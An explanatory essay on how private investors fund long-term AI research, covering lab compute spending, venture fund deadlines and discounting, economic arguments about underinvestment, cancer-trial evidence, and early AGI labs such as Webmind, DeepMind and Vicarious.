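# Private funding of long-term AI research, and how it shapes who builds advanced AI

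## How private money pays for research

Private funding of AI research is money that individuals, companies and investment funds, rather than governments, put into studying and building AI systems. Some of this research pays for itself quickly, but backers of long-horizon research expect its main payoff many years after they spend the money. Research is pre-commercial when it has not yet produced anything to sell. The two often coincide, but a company that sells a chatbot today can put the proceeds into work that will earn nothing until the 2030s, and a company with no product may expect to have one within eighteen months. In both cases, someone has to fund the research until it earns money, and the terms of that funding affect how long the research can run and who controls the results.

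### What the money buys

AI labs spend most of their money on staff and compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The larger companies spend much more on compute than on staff. The research group Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic in the United States and MiniMax and Z.ai in China, all of which sell access to their own models.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
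|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (staff and everything else) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute makes up about 70% of total spending at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year. Anthropic spent a little over twice its revenue, MiniMax about six times and Z.ai nearly twelve times. MiniMax and Z.ai do not plan to make a profit in the foreseeable future, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

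These compute bills grow fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most research compute spending goes to experiments, trial runs and other development work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the last, full-scale training run, which produces the model customers use, at less than half of the total.

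Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Creditors can sell a failed factory's machines, but they would have little to sell from a lab that had spent its money on salaries and rented processors, leaving only some ideas and staff who can take jobs elsewhere. So banks seldom pay for early AI research, and the investors who do usually want shares in return.

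### Who provides it

Angels are wealthy individuals who invest their own money, usually in a company's first months, in exchange for a small stake and, as a rule, little formal say. They have no investors of their own to repay, so they can hold their shares for twenty years if they like. An angel's investment might pay a handful of researchers for a year or two, but it would cover very little of the compute bills described above.

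A venture capital fund pools money from outside investors to buy shares in young companies, and its managers have to return that money within about ten years. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that the investors aim on average for 23% of a company. They also bargain hard over board control and over the right to be repaid first if the company fails or sells for a low price.

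A corporate parent is an established company that owns a research lab and funds it from its other business. For example, Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and Meta founded its lab FAIR in 2013. The money ultimately belongs to the parent's shareholders, but the lab has no contractual deadline for repaying it. The parent has complete control of the lab. It appoints the leaders, owns the results, and can cut the budget at the next annual review.

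Strategic investors differ from ordinary investors because they buy a stake partly for business reasons, such as selling chips or cloud services to the lab. Amazon, for example, invested around $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments from 2023, and according to a company filing of April 2026, the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. Amazon therefore earns revenue from Anthropic even if it never sells a share, which makes it easier to wait a long time for a return on the stake.

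Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries no votes, because it consists of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Another class has no claim on profits but gives 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters to a company controlled by the co-founders. (Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.) A lab can therefore raise money while giving investors almost no control, at least if they are keen to invest in it. An investor that supplies the lab's chips still has some leverage without votes, because the lab needs those chips.

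Philanthropists give money without getting it back. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donors commonly give for a fixed term and a stated purpose, and a lab that wants a second grant has to persuade a funder that the first was worthwhile. Donors exercise control through those conditions and sometimes through a seat on the board.

Some labs are funded by profits that their founders or owners earn elsewhere. The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose trading profits paid for the lab's chips. A lab funded this way doesn't have to repay or obey outside funders, but its funding lasts only as long as the profits continue and the owner stays interested.

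Borrowing suits research less well than these other sources of money, because a lender is owed interest and repayment whether or not the research works. It becomes possible once a lab has customers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the data centres and other infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. That is bold lending by most standards, but it was made against infrastructure and growing sales, so it is little evidence of whether anyone would lend to a lab with neither.

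### Inside a venture fund

Venture funds have the strictest rules, and many startup labs (independent, investor-funded companies that mainly do AI research) depend on them.

A fund's managers, called general partners, first ask for commitments from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. The limited partners promise a sum, and the managers call it in gradually as they find companies to invest in, mostly during the first three to five years. After that, the managers mainly manage their existing investments and put more money into the promising ones. The fund typically lasts ten years, with up to three years of extensions. The managers collect their share of the profits only when they return capital to the limited partners, so they too have a personal reason not to wait indefinitely.

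The companies, meanwhile, raise money in successive rounds, each depending on the results of the one before. Investors call this staged financing. Each round also dilutes the stakes of earlier investors who don't buy new shares. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for 20% of a new lab. The lab then holds three more rounds, and in each it issues new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company. If the fund buys none of them, its stake shrinks to 16%, then 12.8%, then 10.2%. If the lab then sells for $1 billion, the fund receives $102 million. If the research takes longer and the lab needs six more rounds instead of three, the stake falls to 5.2% and the fund receives $52 million from the same sale.

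A diluted stake can still be worth more if the company's value rises enough. But a slow project that needs many rounds to reach the same final price leaves less for its first backers. They can protect themselves by buying their share of every new round, and Gompers and colleagues found that venture capitalists were less flexible about their right to do this than about any other deal term. But to keep a 20% stake through a $2 billion round, a fund must invest $400 million, which is more than many funds have in total.

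The last step is the exit, which turns the shares into cash. Firms in the survey reported that, on average, 15% of their exits were stock-market listings, 53% were sales to another company and 32% were failures. Several venture capitalists admitted that many of the sales were really failures. Only 9% of exits returned more than ten times the money invested, while 24% lost money.

Those few large wins have to make up for the fund's other investments. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. On average, venture firms tell their limited partners to expect about 3.5 times their money after fees, so this fund needs to bring in at least $350 million. If five companies return nothing, three return exactly what the fund invested and one returns five times its investment, the fund gets $80 million. The tenth company has to produce the remaining $270 million, or 27 times the investment.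 Since nobody knows in advance which company will be the tenth, a manager has reason to turn down any company that could not plausibly return that much, however sound it is. A long-term research lab that might build a radically more capable AI could plausibly do so, but the timing of the return is a problem.

The survey's figures on target returns imply that venture capitalists expect to wait about six years for their money. On individual deals, they want an average return of 31% a year and 5.5 times their investment, which would take a little over six years at that rate. The figures they advertise to limited partners, 24% a year and 3.5 times, imply just under six. These estimates are rough because they combine averages across firms that may think quite differently, but the two agree. The firms' planning is also consistent with them, since a fifth of firms do not forecast a company's cash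 flows at all and only 3% forecast seven or more years ahead. The survey predates the present wave of AI labs and covers every sort of startup, so it describes the habits that investors brought to AI, but not whether they kept them.

### The price of waiting

An investor who could earn 25% a year elsewhere will pay less for a distant payoff than for a near one. The usual way to work out how much less is discounting. If *F* is the future sum, *r* the yearly return the investor requires and *t* the number of years, then

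present value = *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Discounting at 25% a year means dividing a future payoff by 1.25 for each year of waiting. A payoff of $1 billion that looks certain is then worth about $328 million today if it arrives in five years, $107 million in ten and $11.5 million in twenty. The table also shows the 31% rate from the survey and a 10% rate, which represents a more patient investor.

| $1 billion arriving in | Worth today at 10% | at 25% | at 31% |
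|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $621 million | $328 million | $259 million |
| 10 years | $386 million | $107 million | $67 million |
| 20 years | $149 million | $11.5 million | $4.5 million |

For a payoff five years away, the patient owner would pay almost twice as much as the investor who requires a 25% return, and for one twenty years away, thirteen times as much. The required return therefore has little effect on whether an investor funds next year's product, but it largely determines whether they fund basic research.

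The 25% rate is a round figure between the returns venture firms advertise to limited partners (an average of 24%, a median of 20%) and the 31% they require of single deals. Gompers and colleagues suggest that early-stage investors may set a high rate because they calculate it for the case where the company succeeds. If so, part of the 31% compensates investors for the risk of failure, and only the rest compensates them for time. Anyone who discounts at 31% and then multiplies by a one-in-ten chance of success has probably counted the same risk twice.

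At a discount rate of 25% a year, $28 billion in twenty years is worth about as much today as $1 billion in five. Investors can therefore justify waiting the extra fifteen years if the return is more than about 28 times as large, and some people think advanced AI could return many times that.

### Three views of who can wait

One view is that private investors will not wait for long-horizon AI research to pay off, because their funds expire and the returns they require make any distant payoff worth almost nothing today. Another is that they will wait if the payoff is large enough to remain valuable after discounting, since they can fund the work one round at a time. A third is that only a patron with its own income can fund such research, because it does not have to give investors an exit by a set date.

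These views differ on questions of fact. One is how high a return investors in AI labs demand, and how large they believe the payoff could be. Another is whether a lab with nothing to sell can show enough progress for new investors to buy in at a higher price, so that early backers can sell before the payoff arrives. A third is whether a patron that is free to wait will keep waiting when its main business has a bad year or a rival releases a product.

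## The case that private investors will not wait

The argument that private investors will spend too little on long-term AI research has three premises. First, the results of basic research, which aims to understand something rather than to make a particular product, leak to rivals, so whoever pays for it keeps only part of the benefit. Second, nobody can foresee what the results will be useful for, so nobody can price them sensibly. Third, venture funds have to return money within about ten years. The ten-year limit applies only to venture funds, but the first two problems would deter any private funder, and economists had described both by the early 1960s.

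### Leaks and unforeseeable uses

The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as a way of producing information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. If they have to decide before seeing it, they may rely on the average past value of similar information. A company can instead keep a discovery secret and sell only products that use it, but the products reveal part of it and employees take more of it to their next jobs.

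Patents let a discoverer charge for only some uses of a discovery. Arrow gave the example of a metal that tests show to be heat-resistant. The discoverer could perhaps charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But an inventor who hears of the result and starts testing related metals has used the information too, and no one could work out what that inventor owes under any practical patent system. This problem is worst for basic research, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers. The sponsor can profit only by restricting their use of the results, which slows down research in general.

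Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research often makes many inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones, so a company may pay for a discovery that turns out to be useful only in someone else's industry. Some companies do basic research anyway, and Nelson inferred from this that society would gain from more research than they pay for. A company keeps spending until another dollar of research brings in only a dollar. If part of the benefit goes to others, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society.

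Almost fifty years later, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but admitted that the 1959 paper had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research. A lot of science turned out to be patentable, including purified proteins and isolated genes, so in some fields less of the benefit leaks to others than the original argument assumed. Nelson also thought that both early papers had treated uncertainty too neatly. Investors can put odds on outcomes they can imagine, but in many cases the researchers themselves had not imagined the path their work took. For example, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led Shockley to new physics and a Nobel Prize.

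Arrow had allowed for exceptions like Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company. A large corporation can act as its own insurer against failed research if it has many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Ordinary insurance would not work, because researchers insured against failure have less reason to succeed. But a dominant company may have less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. If it already earns $1 billion a year and an invention would raise that to $1.2 billion, it gains only $200 million a year, while a newcomer who captured the whole market with the invention would gain $1.2 billion. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, would need to pay for research if society was to get the right amount of it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of computing research, acknowledged serious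 theoretical objections to public subsidies but found that too little money would go into science and technology without subsidies.

Arrow's argument gives a reason to expect too little basic research, but it doesn't depend on how long the research takes. It would apply equally to a week-long project, so it gives no reason to expect companies to prefer a three-year project to an eighteen-year one.

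### The ten-year limit

One argument that private investors will not wait is that venture funds have a deadline. A lab that receives money in year four of a ten-year fund has about six years before the fund is due to close, or nine if the fund uses every extension. If the lab's research needs fifteen years to earn money, the fund will close before the lab has earned any.

This step assumes that the fund can get its money back only once the research pays off. If the fund can sell its shares to a later investor at a profit, its deadline matters much less. The conclusion therefore follows only if later investors are unwilling to buy. They might well be, since each has a deadline too, but that is an empirical question.

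### What cancer trials show about long projects

Researchers can't easily test whether companies neglect long projects, because nobody records the projects that companies chose not to start. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, got around this problem by using patients' survival times in cancer research. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. This takes far longer when most patients would live another ten years without the drug than when they would die within a year. Survival time therefore predicts how long a company would have to wait, even for drugs that no company has tried to develop.

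Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, illustrate the difference. A private company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread through the body. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised cancer.

Budish and colleagues sorted patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive for five years. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, an extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

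Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat or because there is less demand for the drugs, rather than because companies won't wait. Blood cancers such as leukaemia provide a test, because the US regulator accepts blood cell counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug works, so companies needn't wait to see who survives. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and among blood cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Where patients die quickly, so that a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in those cases too.

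A sensible government would also prefer earlier results, so the economists compared public with private trials. An extra 10 percentage points of survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials. Private trials fell by a further 4.4 percentage points, which made their decline about 50% steeper. (Budish and colleagues report the gap as 35% because they divide it by the private decline instead of the public one.) Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. However, the sponsor is unknown for about half of all trials, and public funders may choose long trials partly because companies avoid them, which would widen the gap.

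The economists estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because most cancers lacked the shorter trials that blood cancers had. They valued the loss at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Private investors' impatience accounts for only part of the loss, since shorter trials would have attracted more public research as well.

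*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes this pattern. It reports that drug companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of those four have high survival rates even at stage III. But these are common cancers with many potential customers, so the comparison doesn't separate the length of the wait from the size of the market. Budish and colleagues found a similar decline across stages of the same cancer, which is harder to explain by market size.

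### How much of this applies to AI

In the economists' model, companies are more reluctant than society to take on long projects for two reasons. One is that they may discount the future more heavily. The other is the patent clock, which starts when a company files its patent, usually at the moment of invention, and keeps running during the trials. Suppose a drug works and goes on sale after *T* years. Each year of waiting multiplies its value by *s* for society and by a smaller number, *d*, for the company. With a 20-year patent, the drug's useful life in discounted years is

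to society: *s*^*T* / (1 − *s*)

to the company: (*d*^*T* − *d*^20) / (1 − *d*)

Without a patent limit, the *d*^20 term drops out. The table applies the formulas to waits of 3 and 18 years, the lengths of the two prostate trials. The discount rates are made up for illustration, except for the 25% return, which is typical of venture funds.

| Who is valuing the project | 3-year wait | 18-year wait | Loss from the longer wait |
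|---|---|---|---|
| Society, taking 5% off per year | 17.1 | 7.9 | 54% |
| Company as patient as society, 20-year patent | 10.0 | 0.8 | 92% |
| Company taking 10% off per year, no patent limit | 7.3 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Company taking 10% off per year, 20-year patent | 6.1 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Investor requiring 25% a year, no patent limit | 2.6 | 0.1 | 96% |

The data on cancer trials can't separate the two causes. If the patent clock explains most of the cancer result, little of it applies to AI, because AI labs depend much less on patents than drug companies do. But the last row suggests that an investor who wants 25% a year would be put off by a long wait even without a patent clock.

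A drug company also knows roughly how long its trial will last, while an AI lab may not know within a decade when its research will pay off. That uncertainty makes AI look worse to investors, but a lab can legally sell a half-finished system if someone wants it, while a company cannot legally sell a drug halfway through its trials. The model assumes that a company pays the whole cost at the start, with no staged financing, so it doesn't show whether early investors in a long project could sell their shares to later ones.

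The finding on surrogate endpoints may be the most useful for AI. Investors were more willing to fund long projects when an early measurement could stand in for the final result. An AI lab could use a demonstration or a test score in the same way, provided investors believed it predicted the eventual payoff. Such measures can be misleading, though. For instance, levels of one protein in the blood track the extent of prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers them may not help patients live longer.

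### AI researchers look for money

In the 2000s, a small group of researchers was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of the things a person can. They often argued about whether anyone would pay for it. On an AGI mailing list in November 2007, J. Andrew Rogers advised them to try angel investors before venture funds. A venture fund's limited partners can sue the venture capitalists who run it for not checking investments properly, while angels risk only their own money and can accept very poor odds.

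Richard Loosemore thought that no amount of checking, even with a prototype, could remove the uncertainty about an AGI project in advance, so investors who insisted on removing it would never get AGI. In his view, investors would have to fund AGI as some had funded dot-com companies, before anyone knew whether the technology would work. Rogers called this a weak argument. He replied that anyone who understood the problem well enough to know that no prototype could settle it would be able to build the system. Investors had plenty of money at the time, and he thought they would fund an AI company with a sound business. Alternatively, a researcher clever enough to build AGI could solve an easier problem in computer science and sell the result to pay for AGI.

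Ben Goertzel had already tried to build AGI inside a company. At its peak during the dot-com boom, Webmind reportedly had up to 130 employees, including an AGI research team of 45. It collapsed around 2001 when the bubble burst and the money ran out, at a point when Goertzel believed the system was almost complete. Goertzel and some colleagues kept working on the design, later called CogPrime, and in 2010 he set out what it would cost to build at a reasonable speed:

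| Staff | Number |
|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 |
| Programmers for the underlying software | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual worlds | 5 |
| Testing, administration, documentation and project management | 5 |
| Two research leads and a business manager | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

At about $130,000 per person, the staff would cost $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would bring the total to around $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Goertzel thought the work might cost as little as $10 million outside the United States. The aim was an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child, which researchers could then teach and develop further. He thought this might take three years or as many as eight, but expected impressive progress within five either way.

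Goertzel had discussed the project with people who could afford to fund it, and many were interested. He believed they would have paid if they had been confident that it would work. But an AI professor at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away, and few would read the 900-page book in which he and his colleagues explained the design. By Loosemore's account, Goertzel also doubted that a prototype could settle the matter. He decided that he needed a demonstration striking enough to make people take AGI seriously, as Sputnik had done for space flight, but he could not build it without the money it was meant to raise.

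### Impatience, long odds or weak designs?

Long odds seem to have deterred Goertzel's potential investors more than the long wait did. Wealthy individuals held back too, although they have no limited partners and no ten-year deadline. Suppose an investor put up the $25 million at the start, expected no income for ten years and wanted a return of 10% a year. If success were certain, a payoff of $65 million, or 2.6 times the investment, would be enough. If the investor gave the project one chance in a hundred, the payoff would have to be 100 times larger, or $6.5 billion. Even if the investor wanted 25% a year, the wait would multiply the required payoff by only about nine.

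Perhaps the odds really were that bad because the designs were weak. Goertzel thought Webmind's system was nearly complete in 2001, yet in 2010 he estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented about 40% of CogPrime. The most capable AI systems since then have come from training very large neural networks at great expense, not from assembling many separately designed components as CogPrime did. Anthropic's compute for research and training in 2025 alone cost more than 160 times Goertzel's whole budget. It seems very unlikely that $25 million would have bought human-level AI in 2010 by any method.

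The investors may not have been good judges of AI designs. Like Arrow's blind buyer, they went by what similar things had been worth, and earlier attempts at AGI had failed. Investors who cannot tell a good design from a bad one will turn down both. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that CogPrime was bad, and even if it was, a better project might not have found the money either.

Showing that impatience was the obstacle would require an example of a project that investors expected to succeed but rejected because it would take too long. Neither the mailing-list exchange nor Goertzel's account contains one. Goertzel came closest when he guessed that investors who accepted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would start paying attention in about 2025.

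The work that Goertzel and his colleagues did complete is better evidence that short-term money influences research. After Webmind, they did much of it at Novamente, which earned its income from commercial AI projects. As a result, the 40% of CogPrime that existed by 2010 consisted largely of parts that customers' projects could use, rather than the parts Goertzel thought would make the best basis for AGI. Still, some private investors at the time accepted long odds and distant payoffs. DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, found private backers for AGI research while it had nothing to sell.

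## The case that a large enough prize makes investors wait

In 2009, a year before he helped found DeepMind, Shane Legg used his blog to criticise the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he saw it, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of producing something safe. Legg thought that betting on a single, narrow approach would almost certainly fail, and suggested that the institute become a kind of venture capital firm for AGI instead. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and pick up new teams with new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety, and once a team made serious progress, the priority would be to make that team's design as safe as possible.

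Legg was trying to improve the odds of safe AGI, but his plan would also suit someone who wanted to make money. Goertzel's potential backers had to decide whether one design would work. An investor following Legg's plan could be wrong about most designs, as long as it was cheap to find out which ones failed and the successful one was worth enough to cover the cost of the others.

### Cheap failures and a large prize

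Venture capitalists already depend on rare, very large wins. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) gives the example of Sequoia Capital, which invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista dominated web search. Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion when the firm sold it in 2005, enough to cover more than 300 investments of the same size that returned nothing. Bessemer, another well-known venture firm, had turned down the chance to invest in Google.

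Even professional investors miss companies like Google, so they have reason to invest in stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argued in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (2015) that investors can hardly learn a new technology company's potential any other way.

Suppose an AGI project needs three rounds of funding, and the project ends if the work funded by any round fails. If all three rounds succeed, the project is worth $10 billion. These figures are made up and, for now, leave out the time value of money.

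| Round | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of getting as far as this round | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 20% | 100% | $10 million |
| 2 | $100 million | 30% | 20% | $20 million |
| 3 | $1 billion | 50% | 6% | $60 million |
| Total | $1.11 billion | 3% | – | $90 million |

A 3% chance of $10 billion is worth $300 million on average. An investor who had to pay for all three rounds at the start would spend $1.11 billion and so lose $810 million on average. An investor who pays for each round only after the last one succeeds spends $90 million on average and gains $210 million. The odds and the prize are the same for both, but the second investor stops after spending $10 million 80% of the time and reaches the $1 billion round only 6% of the time.

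Legg's plan would repeat this across many teams. Ten teams would cost $900 million on average and give a 26% chance of at least one success. It would take 23 teams to make success more likely than not. These odds assume that the teams succeed or fail independently. If they all share a mistaken idea about how to build AGI, backing more of them doesn't help much.

Staging also requires an investor who will actually stop funding a project after an early failure. Founders would prefer one who promises to continue. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that this promise costs more when a project is more likely to fail early, so investors who make it choose less radical projects. Legg's rule of dropping stalled teams may therefore get more unusual teams started than a more lenient rule would.

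The rule will also end some good projects, because long-horizon research can go for years without visible progress. Suppose that half the projects that deserve to pass round 1 look like failures at the time, so that only 10% pass. The investor's average gain falls from $210 million to $100 million, which is still attractive, but anyone who wants the research to succeed loses half of the projects that could have succeeded.

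The first test also has to be fairly cheap. If round 1 cost more than $220 million, the project would lose money on average even if investors funded it in stages. In 2020 the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued that only a narrow band of technologies suits venture funds, and the example suggests that the cost of early tests is one reason. Venture funds suit a software idea that a few people can try out in a year better than an AI idea that researchers can test only by training a very large model, however large the prize.

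### Who does the waiting

Staging also offers a way around the ten-year limit on venture funds. A project that has passed round 1 has a 15% chance of winning $10 billion, for an expected payoff of $1.5 billion. It will need another $400 million on average for the remaining rounds, so it is worth about $1.1 billion. The first investor could sell at that price and leave someone else to wait for AGI. If each round takes three years, nobody has to hold the shares for more than three years of the nine-year project.

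Selling early doesn't make the wait free, because the buyer will discount the payoff too. If the rounds are three years apart and every investor requires 25% a year, the average gain in today's money shrinks from $210 million to about $4 million. The prize would have to be about $61 billion, instead of $10 billion, to bring the gain back to $210 million. (This probably overstates the problem, since some of the 25% covers the risk of failure, which the example already counts.)

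A large enough prize can, in principle, compensate investors for both the low odds and the wait. But the first investor has to find a buyer for its stake in year three, and the project has to raise new money in years three and six.

### When the next round doesn't come

Financing risk is the chance that a project passes its test but ends because nobody will pay for the next stage. Suppose the project in the example can raise each later round only 60% of the time, even when its results are good. The average gain then falls from $210 million to about $64 million. The investor breaks even at 25% and loses about $4 million on average at 20%. The effect is large because the project has to raise money twice, so at 60% per round, only 36% of projects with good enough results would get both rounds. Research that takes decades might need six later rounds, and at the same rate a project would get all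 of them less than 5% of the time.

Round 3 in this example costs $1 billion and buys an even chance of $10 billion, so it is odd that investors would ever turn it down. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) noticed this problem and, in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, built a model in which investors are rational, have plenty of money between them and still sometimes refuse a sound project.

Their explanation depends on the price a company can be sold for. Suppose investors expect that nobody will fund a company next year. Buyers can then offer less for it, because they know it will soon run out of money. The company is therefore worth less to investors today, perhaps so little that funding it is a bad deal. Next year's investors will reason the same way, so the forecast comes true. An expectation of continued funding would also have come true.

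In the model, investors always fund the strongest companies, because a company that is valuable enough is worth funding even if others hold back. They never fund the weakest companies, and they fund the ones in between only in good times. This helps the argument for a large prize, since a big enough payoff would put a lab among the companies that investors always fund. But investors would have to agree that the payoff was both large and reasonably likely, and they disagreed about that for most of the history of AGI research.

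An investor could protect a company from bad markets by paying for several rounds at once, but founders will usually spend the money even if the early results are poor. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that contracts can't fully prevent this, because nobody can specify in advance every result that should end a research project. Venture capitalists sometimes promise money in instalments tied to milestones, but these deals rarely cover more than one future round, and milestones are hard to define for the most novel work.

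The table shows who loses from this by comparing the original project with a safer one whose first round succeeds 80% of the time. Each project has a 60% chance of raising each later round that isn't already paid for, and it spends whatever money it has.

| Chance that round 1 succeeds | Average gain if investors pay one round at a time | Average gain if they pay for rounds 1 and 2 at the start |
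|---|---|---|
| 20% | $64 million | $34 million |
| 80% | $288 million | $466 million |

It makes sense to protect only the safer project, because the extra $100 million for the riskier one would usually go to a project that had already failed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make the same contrast between a coal power plant, which investors can fund in full because the technology is established, and a new kind of biofuel refinery, which needs pilot plants first. The most experimental projects are therefore the most exposed to changes in the market.

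A richer investor does not necessarily solve the problem. An investor with enough money for two rounds still has to decide whether to fund the second, and if the market is bad by then, will see the same poor prospects as everyone else. In the model, an investor who has made no binding commitment avoids the problem only if they can fund the company alone indefinitely. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that if a company needs $5 million a year and the investor's money earns 10%, this would take $50 million. By the same calculation, a lab that needs $1 billion a year would require a backer with $10 billion to set aside. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect large companies with their own income to fund innovation more steadily than venture investors do, and the biggest venture funds to have some of the same advantage.

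### What investors fund when money is plentiful

If financing risk holds back experimental projects, investors should fund more of them when money is easy to raise. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this in their 2013 paper on 12,285 US startups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. They followed them until the end of 2010. They measured how busy the market was when a startup got its first investment by counting the other startups that got theirs in the same three months.

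| Startups first funded in | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The startups from busier quarters failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more and produced more influential patents. Because share prices and industries differ between periods, the economists adjusted these raw averages for factors such as industry, location and the amount of money raised, and, when comparing values, for the year of listing. After these adjustments, startups from a quarter busier than 75% of the others had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for those from a quarter busier than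 only 25%. Companies from the busier quarter that listed were worth about $54 million more.

The common explanation that investors get careless in booms and fund worse companies would account for the failures, but not for the bigger successes. The pattern seems partly to result from careless newcomers backing the failures while skilled investors back the successes, but it also appeared when the economists compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet periods. Experienced investors accounted for most of the increase in the value of successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan in an interview that investors in hot markets fund everything they would have funded anyway, and more radical projects as well.

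Perhaps the radical ideas came first and attracted the money. To test this, the economists looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so they have little interest in new technology. But pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good year for buyout funds tends to bring money into venture funds too. When money came in this way, investors still moved towards startups that failed more often and succeeded on a larger scale, and the effect was stronger than in the simple comparison. The result would be misleading if whatever filled the buyout funds also made new startups riskier a year or two later, which is possible but not obviously likely.

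Without the startups first funded during the dot-com boom, from 1998 to 2000, the link between busy markets and failure is less than half as strong, although it doesn't disappear. The link between busy markets and higher value at listing hardly changes.

This is fairly good evidence that investors will accept lower odds for a larger prize when they expect other investors to keep paying, but much weaker evidence that they will wait longer. Successful startups from busy and quiet periods took almost the same time to reach the stock market, roughly four years from their first funding. Easy money seems to have changed how much risk investors took, but the data contain no sign that it lengthened their usual timetable.

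### DeepMind and Vicarious

Founders Fund, a venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, two AI labs that started in 2010. Both labs wanted to build AI that could learn as generally as a person, drew on ideas about how the brain works, and ended up inside Google's parent company, Alphabet. But DeepMind's first investors got their money back in a little over three years, while Vicarious stayed independent for about twelve.

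Vicarious raised money in stages, much as the theory suggests. It started with backing from Founders Fund and several technology entrepreneurs, and raised another $15 million in 2012. In October 2013 it announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Luis von Ahn, who helped develop CAPTCHAs, was unimpressed and said he saw such claims every few months. Investors were keener, and within six months the company had raised another $40 million from Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg, Vinod Khosla and others, according to Vicarious (2020). The demonstration fell far short of general intelligence, but it gave investors a result to judge.

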